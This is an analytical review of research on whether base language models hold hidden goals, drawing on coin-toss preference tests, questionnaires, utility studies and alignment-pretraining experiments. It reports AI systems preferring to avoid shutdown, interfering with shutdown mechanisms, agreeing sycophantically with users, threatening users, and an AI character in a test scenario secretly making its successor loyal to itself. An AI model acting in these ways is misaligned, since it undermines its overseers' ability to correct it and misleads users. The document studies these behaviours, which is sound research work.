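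$$w^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_w\sum_y p(y\mid c,w)\,U(y)$$

Suppose the sentence about financial records continues with "accountant" 60% of the time, "bookkeeper" 30% and "auditor" 10%. To predict the article well, a network has to anticipate these nouns and give "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" 0.3. A network with the goal of making the person a bookkeeper would anticipate the same nouns but give "a" a probability above 0.3. Finding "accountant" in the activations with a probe therefore doesn't show which of the two networks is being probed.

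Rhyme planning looks more like pursuit of an outcome, because the model selects "rabbit" and then writes words that lead to it. But human poets also plan this way, so predicting a poet's words involves estimating which rhyme the poet has in mind and how the line would reach it. The target also depends on the context, since a different first line gives a different rhyme, and an outside signal for "green" can replace it. A target would count as the network's own objective only if it recurred in unrelated texts and shifted the probabilities away from what real writers do. Tests of preferences have to check for both.

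The findings weaken one argument against hidden goals, that a transformer cannot look ahead within a forward pass. If training ever gave a base model a goal of its own, the model would already have some of the mechanisms needed to pursue it.

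## Evidence on preferences over outcomes

If a network prefers an outcome, its predictions should favor that outcome more often than real text does. But the rate in real text is hard to know. For example, nobody has counted how often a man like David gets the job in the stories that a model trained on. A fair coin avoids this problem because each side should have a probability of 50%, no matter what depends on the toss. Marks and colleagues used coin tosses to compare the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the base model it came from.

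### The coin toss

In their prompt, a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. In their example, heads means working out the probability that two dice add up to 7, and tails means writing a program to calculate how much toxic chemical to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The user announces the toss, and the text stops just before the result, so the model has to predict the user's next word rather than reply as the assistant.

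Anthropic had already measured which tasks the post-trained model prefers. The dice problem was among its favorites and the poisoning program among its least preferred. The model continued the example with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. If we count only those two words, heads, the preferred result, had a probability of about 0.99. For a fair coin, that raises the expected loss from 0.69 nats to 2.25, a larger increase than for the network that gave David a 0.9 chance of the job.

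The full experiment paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and ran all 25 pairs twice, swapping heads and tails, for 50 prompts. The swap cancels out any constant bias toward heads or tails. A model that always gave heads 60% would give the preferred task 60% in half the prompts and 40% in the other half, which averages to 50%. Across the 50 prompts, the post-trained model gave its preferred outcomes substantially higher probabilities. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

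This is the most direct evidence that a base model doesn't favor particular outcomes. The correct answer is known in advance, and the post-trained version's results show that the test can detect a preference. Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations for the post-trained model's bias, but the base model's behavior can be explained without them.

The test could still miss a preference, mainly because the tasks it counted as preferred were the ones the assistant prefers. If the base model instead favored stories in which ambitious people succeed, it would still give each side of the coin about 50%, because neither dice problems nor poisoning programs have much to do with such stories. It would also give about 50% if it failed to connect the coin with the tasks. The 50 prompts also reuse the same ten tasks in one format, so they are far from 50 independent tests.

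A broader version would test for both preference and stability, without requiring researchers to guess the preference in advance. They could write coin tosses into novels, forum posts and news reports, with a hundred varied outcomes depending on the tosses. They would use half of the documents to find which outcomes the model favors, then check whether it favors the same ones in the other half. Coins in fiction often land the way the plot requires, so the model would have to favor the same outcomes across different kinds of document.

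### Self-preservation before and after reinforcement learning

Most other studies ask models questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic compared pretrained models with versions given increasing amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals and that more reinforcement learning increased the expressed preference for avoiding shutdown.

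Some of this was present before any reinforcement learning. Pretrained models with 22 and 52 billion parameters chose self-preserving answers about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed close to 50%. One reader suspected that the "pretrained" models had already had some assistant training, but Perez said they had not. Another commenter thought a much larger base model might have a far stronger tendency toward self-preservation, though a rise in the two largest models is weak evidence for a trend.

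It is also unclear how often a model with no preference should choose survival. The prompts presented each question as a dialogue, so the base model was predicting the reply of a speaker labeled "Assistant". Its training text described many people who wanted to live and fictional computers that refused to be switched off. If nine in ten such speakers would choose survival, an accurate predictor with no preference of its own would give that answer a 90% probability. Nobody knows the true proportion, so a score above 50% doesn't establish that the model favors survival.

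Results from one company's base models may not hold for another's. Perez and colleagues also reported that large pretrained models strongly tended to agree with a user's stated opinion. In one question, a researcher called Alice says she disagrees that her field is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant thinks it is. Perez and colleagues thought such agreement was perhaps to be expected, because people with similar views often talk to each other online.

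A later rerun on OpenAI's base models found very little of this tendency to agree with the user. GPT-3 agreed about 54% of the time, or 57% with a prompt closer to Anthropic's, and the base version of GPT-4 agreed 57% of the time. Agreement did not increase with model size.

The two analyses initially measured agreement differently. If a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.51 on every question, its average probability of agreeing is 51%, but it favors agreement on 100% of questions. The person who did the rerun tried both measures, but the results for OpenAI's models barely changed. The discrepancy between the analyses remains unexplained, although different pretraining data could account for it.

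Measurements inside a newer model suggest that the tendency to agree with the user comes partly from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the post-trained version had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Choosing heads for their strength in one version exaggerates the difference, and a line fitted to the early heads put the post-trained effects only about a third higher. But this agreement is a response to context rather than a preference for a particular outcome, because a user with the opposite opinion would get the opposite answer.

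### Why questionnaires are weak evidence about base models

Base models often respond to the layout of a questionnaire more than to its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, including base versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All the models were biased toward whichever answer was labeled A, and the smaller ones chose it nearly every time. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2's answers look like those of a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

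The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, using every possible order where they could. This removed the advantage of the letter A, and the base models' answers were then split almost evenly among the options. One question asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. Most people answer "no", so a model that predicted completed survey forms well would favor "no" too. The near-even split therefore shows that the models' answers depended little on what the question asked. For the same reason, a near-even split on a question about shutdown would be poor evidence of neutrality.

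Newer base models have the same problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave opinion-poll questions with two to five options to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues did not interpret this as a value preference, because nobody had trained the models to reply with an option number.

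One remedy is to replace the question with the beginning of a sentence. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used 50 openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", read each animal's probability from the model's output, and averaged the results. This suits a base model much better, because the model only has to continue a sentence. But "my" refers to whoever is supposed to be writing, so a high probability for "dog" may only reflect how often people write that word.

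### Coherent choices in chat models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models get larger. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked models which of two they would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders to offset any bias toward "A" or "B".

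They then tried to explain each model's choices by assigning every outcome *o* an average utility $\mu_o$ and a variance $\sigma_o^2$. The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability Φ(*z*), where

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Φ converts *z*, the standardized difference, into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Each outcome has the same average and variance in every comparison, so the formula fits badly if a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to a third outcome *w*, and *w* to *x*.

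The formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle of this kind. The value these models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

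All of this evidence comes from chat models. Mazeika and colleagues used 33 models for most of their experiments, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, but no base models. They found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the likely cause. If so, base models might already share some of these preferences. But developers also post-train models toward similar ideas of a helpful assistant, and comparing chat models can't separate the two explanations.

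Coherence also doesn't show whether the preferences belong to the network or to a character it is playing. In the same study, the researchers told a chat model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network could therefore produce quite different preferences depending on the character it was told to play. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that persona descriptions changed which tasks the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B preferred.

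Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences stayed the same when the setting changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar answers in seven languages, when the question contained typos, and after long passages of software-engineering work. This is good evidence that the assistant's stated preferences are stable. However, the researchers still asked the assistant what it preferred in every version, so the tests don't show whether those preferences would affect a detective story it wrote.

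The researchers also suggest that a chat model that always picks "A" on some pairs, whichever option comes first, is indifferent between the two and uses the letter as a default. Averaging the answers over both orders turns them into an even split, which made the utilities fit the other choices much better. This explanation is plausible for a model that chooses consistently on other pairs. For the base models that Liu and colleagues tested, it would imply indifference on nearly every political question, but those models may not have been answering the questions at all.

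### Comparing base models with their successors

The best comparisons measure the same preference before and after post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) did this for attitudes toward countries in seven model families. In six of them, the models favored some countries over others more strongly after post-training. In Qwen, one of the clearest cases, the spread between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. In English, models from all three Western developers became less favorable to China, while models from three of the four Chinese developers became more favorable to it.

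These changes suggest that most of the national preferences in the finished models came from post-training. They are weaker evidence that the base models were neutral. A base model could show a small spread because it treated the countries alike or because it often failed to answer in the required form. The pretraining text isn't neutral about countries, so a model that predicts it accurately could still show some spread.

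Two other recent studies found clear biases in systems that people use, but their results apply less directly to base models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. This improves on asking for opinions because the choice has a consequence within the experiment. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The design requires models that follow instructions, so a base model would need a different test.

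*OptimismBench* (2026) is closer to the question about David, because it measured whether models overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Of the 16 models in its main comparison, 14 were too optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it without bias, so the bias appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability.

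This suggests that a test with known odds could miss a bias that affects less certain predictions. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its preferred task even in a coin toss, but a weaker preference in a base model might not show up in that test. A version of *OptimismBench* for base models would have to compare the forecasts with how often people write about success rather than how often they succeed.

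### Shutdown and self-improvement

The studies above test for preferences in general. Janus's essay made more specific forecasts: a base model would not, on its own account, resist shutdown, improve itself or make text easier to predict.

The evidence on shutdown from base models consists mainly of answers to questions like those in Perez and colleagues' study. Researchers have since observed some frontier models interfering with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. These models had tools and an assigned task, so the result doesn't show how a base model would behave without an assignment. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, which tests a model's choice between "KEEP" and "STOP", treats "KEEP" as behavior that resembles self-preservation but doesn't infer a motive from it.

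A coin toss would be a better test for a base model. One version of the document could state that tails will switch off the computer writing it, and another could state that heads will. If the model gave a higher probability to whichever side kept the computer running, in both technical logs and science fiction, imitation of stories about rebellious machines would be a less convincing explanation.

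Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a base model tries to improve itself. The network can't change its own weights while generating text, so it could act only by writing something that led a person or program to change them. Researchers could look for a preference without giving it that opportunity by having the model predict a coin flip that decides whether a laboratory trains it further. Even odds would support Janus's forecast for that situation, although a model that didn't understand training would also give them.

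### Repetition loops

The remaining forecast is that a base model won't make text easier to predict. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence until the program stops them, especially at low temperatures, which seems at first to contradict this forecast. The next word is then almost certain and the loss on the model's own text is close to zero, which is nearly the best possible result for an agent that wants predictable text.

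Much of the repetition comes from the program that chooses the words. Suppose a model has just written the same sentence twice, and it now gives that sentence's first word a probability of 0.4 and each of twelve other words a probability of 0.05. From this same prediction, a program that samples according to the probabilities starts the sentence again 40% of the time, one that samples at a temperature of 0.5 does so 84% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely word does so every time.

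Each repetition then makes another one more likely. This is often the right prediction, since a line that has already appeared five times in a row probably belongs to a song chorus, a computer log or spam. If the probability of another repeat rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, ordinary sampling produces four more repeats in a row about 17% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely continuation repeats the line every time and cannot leave the loop.

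Loops can also occur at a temperature of 1, where the program samples from the network's probabilities unchanged and small prediction errors can have large effects. Suppose that real text enters a loop after one sentence in 10,000 and the model's text after one in 1,000, and that both have a one in 1,000 chance of leaving after each repeat. Outside loops, the model's error adds only about 0.0007 nats per sentence to its loss, so training does little to correct it. But over a very long text, about 50% of the model's sentences would be in loops, compared with about 9% in real text.

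The model in this example predicts repetition too often, but this may be because it learned to copy earlier passages slightly too readily rather than because it prefers easy text. Pretraining also gives it little practice at escaping loops in its own output, because the network always continues existing documents.

Some models even stop repeating text when more repetition would be easier to predict. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked an AI assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times. The output eventually broke down into text that resembled the model's pretraining data, although another "company" would have been far more predictable. A preference for easily predicted text would produce the opposite behavior. The model had received post-training, so this is only indirect evidence about base models.

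A direct test would take real documents in which a sentence has just appeared twice and compare how often it appears a third time with the probability a base model assigns to that repetition. If the model's probability were too high, the choice between dates and random characters could help explain why. A faulty copying habit would affect only the repeated sentences, whereas a preference for predictable text should also make the model favor the dates. The same choice also tests Janus's forecast.

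## How the goals a base model expresses change with context

Base models often express goals, because their training text is full of people who want things. A goal could belong to the network itself only if it persisted when the prompt changed.

### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model estimates what kind of person probably wrote the text so far, including that person's beliefs and aims, and uses the estimate to predict what they will write next. A toy experiment shows how this can happen. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. A-authors believe every statement on one list, B-authors believe every statement on another, and gullible authors believe both lists, even where they conflict. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single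 author, without labeling who wrote which.

The network's own articles split about as evenly as the authors did: 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author and 36% only with a gullible author. A probe of its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. That is close to the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two lists are equally long and share no statements. A gullible author would then have a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five statements from a single list, so even an ideal observer would misidentify about 2% of authors. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average value for A-authors, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

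This network's articles contradict one another, but most are individually coherent. Andreas concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve any particular statement. The even split also means that the network's output doesn't obviously favor any one of its authors.

Real text gives similar results on a narrow scale. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. The unit represented the attitude of whichever customer the network was imitating.

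The prompt can change an author's apparent aims as well. One set of test questions covers urban legends and other topics on which the most common answer online is wrong. Language models answered about 38% of these truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the network already had the information to answer more of them truthfully than it did in the character of a conspiracy theorist. The Professor Smith prompt still produced wrong answers to 42% of the questions, and Andreas notes that models often fail to keep track of what an author believes.

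### Twenty questions

If a model narrows down which character it is writing only as the text goes on, there may be no fact about the character's secrets until the text states them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this with twenty questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A user asks an assistant such as ChatGPT to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The assistant names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

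A person who had chosen a lemon at the start would say "lemon" both times. A model that had silently chosen a lemon would likewise give "lemon" nearly all the probability each time, because its activations depend only on the text so far, which is the same in both cases. If the model instead gives "lemon" a probability of 0.5, "pear" 0.3 and "apple" 0.2, two attempts will name different objects 62% of the time, because the probability of a match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns a reduced version of the game into a web application for students, compares the game to a variant described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the questions gradually determine the object.

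The test is good evidence that the model had not settled on one object. It isn't evidence that the model has no goal, since an answerer who badly wanted to win would do best to keep as many possibilities open as the answers allowed. The result also depends on how the system is set up. Shanahan and colleagues note that a developer could give the assistant a hidden notepad on which it writes "lemon" before the first question, and every regenerated answer should then agree with the note. Their example is a chat product, although they concentrate on base models in the rest of the paper.

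Shanahan and colleagues also claim that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. Their game doesn't establish this. A version that tested for preferences would generate many endings for the same story and count the outcomes. Even if David won in some endings and lost in others, the simulator could still have a preference that makes him win too often. Anthropic's coin-toss tests are more informative about preferences because they compare a base model's probabilities with a known 50%.

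### Are a base model's values consistent?

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can have a single persona if the same values explain both. A hidden goal would amount to a persona that belonged to the network itself and showed in the documents it wrote, whichever speaker it was imitating.

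Studies seem to disagree about how consistent base models are. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-control, to six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different prompts and temperatures. After post-training, answers varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-control. The correlations between traits were also more like those found in people. For instance, people who report less anxiety tend to report more self-control, a pattern that appeared only in the post-trained models.

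Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found the opposite. They asked models several related questions on each of more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights. Their inconsistency score is 0 if a model gives its answers the same probabilities every time and about 0.46 if it switches completely from support to opposition. On American topics in English, the base version of Llama 3 70B averaged 0.12, its chat version 0.19 and human participants 0.29, so the base model was the most consistent of the three.

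The two results are compatible if the base models had no strong opinions. Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 0.5 on every question. Moore and colleagues' measure would rate it perfectly consistent, because its probabilities never change. But answers sampled from those probabilities would contradict each other half the time, so the model would look very unstable on a measure like the one Han and colleagues used. Earlier survey studies found that many base models give near-even answers once researchers correct for their tendency to choose whichever option comes first. The larger models that Moore and colleagues tested may have had more definite views, but a good consistency score alone can't show that.

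Consistency also varied more by topic in the chat version of Llama 3 than in the base model. The chat version's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, which resembles a person with firm views on one subject and mixed feelings about another. The base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

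People's and models' descriptions of themselves may not match their behavior. When Han and colleagues told post-trained models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly more likely to give in to a user's conflicting opinion. The researchers ran these behavioral tests only on post-trained models. If self-description is a poor guide to the behavior of a model trained to have one character, it is likely to be a worse guide to a base model's behavior.

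*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed OLMo-3 7B, a model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. For each of four personas, the researchers looked for a direction that, when added to the network's activations, made its text express the persona more strongly. These directions appeared early in pretraining and stayed stable from then on. So the network keeps a lasting representation of a certain kind of character, which it needs to predict such characters, but how strongly it expresses the character still depends on the text.

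A model with one identity behind all its characters might also be able to recognize its own writing. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can do this and base models can't. That fits the view that post-training supplies most of whatever self a model has, although a base model might fail because it is bad at answering questions about authorship.

### Teaching a model what AIs are like

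Hostile or power-seeking talk by AI characters is the main reason people suspect a hidden goal. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used a version of GPT-4, threatened users and professed love for one of them. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such hostile talk to science fiction, where rogue AIs that attack people to protect themselves are common. This is plausible, but someone who believes in hidden goals could answer that a model with a goal to protect would talk the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change only the text about AI in a model's training data.

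For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline used this text unchanged. For the second version, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents, and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. The other two used the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

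The researchers tested each model by telling it that it was an AI assistant and giving it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either have it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as survival, resources or influence. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, which included both orders of the options. They had also put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining, so these base models were more familiar with the format than GPT-2 or GPT-3.

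Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks. The researchers wrote no documents for these so they could test whether any effect spread to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

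| What the base model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

As the last row shows, documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned choices by four-fifths on the questions they covered, and by slightly more on the questions they did not. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker, because adding them raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could come from a model with little idea of what an AI assistant would do. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary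 discussion of AI does harm, because removing that discussion lowered the rate on both sets of questions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model that had read about misaligned AIs also ended up less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

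The timing of the good examples made little difference. Models that read them only in the last 1% of base-model training had a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that read them throughout. The models that read the good examples lost two to four percentage points on average on tests of general ability. The researchers could afford only one training run for each main version, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%.

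### A learned character or a goal of its own?

Simulator theory easily explains these results. The prompt says that an AI assistant faces a choice, and the model predicts what such an assistant would do. If its training data included millions of documents in which AIs turn down power, it should predict that this one will too. A model trained without discussion of AI has to base its prediction on text about assistants in general, most of whom are helpful people.

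Whether an inner optimizer could explain these results depends on where its goal came from. One argument in AI safety holds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. If the misaligned answers came from such a goal, and the goal came from being good at prediction, the four models should have produced them at about the same rate, since they had the same design and were trained on nearly the same text. Instead, the rates ranged from 9% to 51%. A learned character should change when the stories about it change, but it would be strange for a change to 1% of the training text to remove a goal that arises in any capable predictor.

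These models may have been too small to develop the goal in question. At 6.9 billion parameters, they could not carry out the more elaborate kinds of misbehavior, and Tice and colleagues describe them as well behind the frontier. But if they were too small to have the goal, the 45% baseline was never evidence of one either. It is also possible that the documents gave the network itself a new goal, instead of changing its idea of an AI assistant. The questions can't rule this out, because they ask about an AI assistant. Researchers could test it by putting similar choices to a human character, such as an executive who could secretly keep control of a company after retiring. If the training changed only the AI character, the executive should act as before. If the executive also became more willing to give up power, the change would extend beyond the AI character, though the network might still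 have learned only a general lesson about how stories go.

Neither version of the test would detect a goal that the network concealed. But the experiment removes one popular argument for a concealed goal, that AI characters keep talking about power and survival, because that talk depends heavily on what people have written about AI.

The same conclusion applies to evidence from inside a model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, found that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common ideas about AI, including some about robots and machines. The paper cautions that an active representation of dangerous AI doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals. The model could also use that representation to write a fictional villain.

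### Chatbots in the training data

Pretraining data now includes conversations with real chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that people have posted on the web. A base model trained on this text can present itself as an AI assistant without any post-training, which makes it easier to mistake one character the network produces for the network itself.

Small models do this less than one might expect. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked two base models about consciousness and inner life in five forms, including a plain question and a story about a chatbot. One of the models was Pythia-410M, whose developers collected its training text before chatbot transcripts were common. It described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and on inspection all 62 were accidents. When asked whether it was conscious, it typically continued as a person discussing meditation or answering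 a reporter.

The second, OLMo 2 1B, was trained on text that did include chatbot transcripts, and it wrote as an AI mostly when the text called for a chatbot. It did so in 765 continuations collected during its training, and 74% of these were in the story about a chatbot. When Šekrst asked the question plainly, it wrote as an AI 0.8% of the time.

After post-training, OLMo 2 became much more likely to write as an AI. Šekrst traced part of the change by counting how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in different collections of text. The phrase never appears in Pythia's pretraining text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection that closely matches OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations used for post-training.

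*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. The researchers found a direction in the activations of post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to the assistant character, then added it to the base versions. The base models then described themselves mostly as helpful kinds of people and wrote less about having a spiritual or religious purpose. The direction's association with being an AI apparently came later, in post-training.

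The training data of newer base models contains far more chatbot text. An informal study, *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 an opening line announcing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when the model's training data ended. Many of the 150 continuations were incoherent, but the others included competent homework help and a polite statement that Claude has no political views. The model usually began by inventing a description of the AI, and the character then behaved accordingly. A GPT-5 introduced as the most powerful AI ever to exist talked about designing itself a body. In one exchange, a Grok character agreed to plan an assassination after some bullying.

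Another user gave the same base model code that appeared to ask one of two commercial chatbots what it would wish for. The model wished for peace and understanding when writing as GPT-4o-mini, and replied that an AI has no personal wishes when writing as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a more generic chat format, one of about 30 replies was a wish to kill the president. These examples show that a base model writes "the AI" as many characters with conflicting aims, but they were selected from casual experiments, so we can't tell from them how common each character is.

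Language models still sometimes misidentify themselves after post-training. *who do llms self identify as* asked 190 models who they were, and about 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. The author attributes this partly to chatbot text in the pretraining data.

Chatbot text also makes it harder to test base models for stable goals. If a model writes as the same assistant character in response to many different questions, it will express the same aims each time, and this could look like a preference of the network that holds across contexts. Testers can address this by including documents in which no assistant would appear, such as a medieval chronicle or a shipping invoice, because a goal of the network's own should still have some effect there.

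### How well do base models simulate people?

So far the evidence has mostly favored simulator theory, but "simulator" is too strong a word if it suggests a faithful copy of the people who wrote the training text. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict how groups of people answer questions. The benchmark combines 20 existing datasets from surveys and experiments, with participants from more than 130 countries. In one question, a train is about to kill five people, and the participant can divert it to a track where it will kill two.

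The score compares three sets of percentages: the human answers *P*, the model's prediction *Q*, and an even split among the options, *U*. For a single question it is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. Suppose 80% of people would divert the train. The even split is then off by 30 points. A model that predicted 55% would be off by 25 points and score about 17. (For the benchmark itself, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

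The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90, slightly below the model in this example. The best model overall, the chat model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Larger models generally did better. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, which is worse than guessing an even split.

Part of the gap between base and chat models comes from how Hu and colleagues measured their predictions. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the option letters, but asked chat models to state percentages in words. A chat model can therefore describe public opinion directly, while a base model has to express the same information through its choice of a letter, a format that base models often handle badly. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided, and some small models did worse after it.

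A defender of simulator theory could reply that pretraining teaches a model to predict documents, and few documents record how a thousand people answered a survey. This defense is reasonable, but it means abandoning the idea that a base model's text is a fair sample of human behavior. That matters for the search for hidden goals. If researchers don't know how often real writers let someone like David win, a score of 15.90 suggests that they can't find out from another base model.

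A low score isn't evidence of a goal, though, because it measures how far the predictions were from the human answers but not in which direction.

### When a bias becomes a goal

Some errors persist across prompts. For example, many base models tend to choose the answer labeled A. This bias is as stable as a hidden goal would have to be, but it favors a particular token regardless of what choosing that token leads to.

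A bias of this kind can produce even a perfectly reliable result. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) formally defines simulation and applies the definition to a coin toss. A model simulates a fair coin for an observer if its outputs, translated into heads and tails, have the probabilities the observer expects from the coin. In one example of failure, a model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, whether the user writes "flip a coin" or "toss a coin". Always picking the more likely word then gives heads every time, even though the network's probabilities were nearly right.

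Biases about events are harder to separate from goals than biases about letters. Suppose that in real stories like David's, the head of the company backs him half the time. He gets the job in 80% of the stories with that backing and 20% of those without it, or 50% overall. A base model that writes the backing into 60% of its stories will give him the job 56% of the time. That bias is stable and affects the outcome, but it could come from training data with too many stories about supportive bosses.

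Researchers could test whether the model has a preference for David by writing a prompt in which the head of the company has already turned against him. A model whose only error concerned supportive bosses would then give him the job 20% of the time, as real writers do. A model that preferred David would still give him the job more often than that, perhaps by having his rival withdraw or the board overrule the head of the company.

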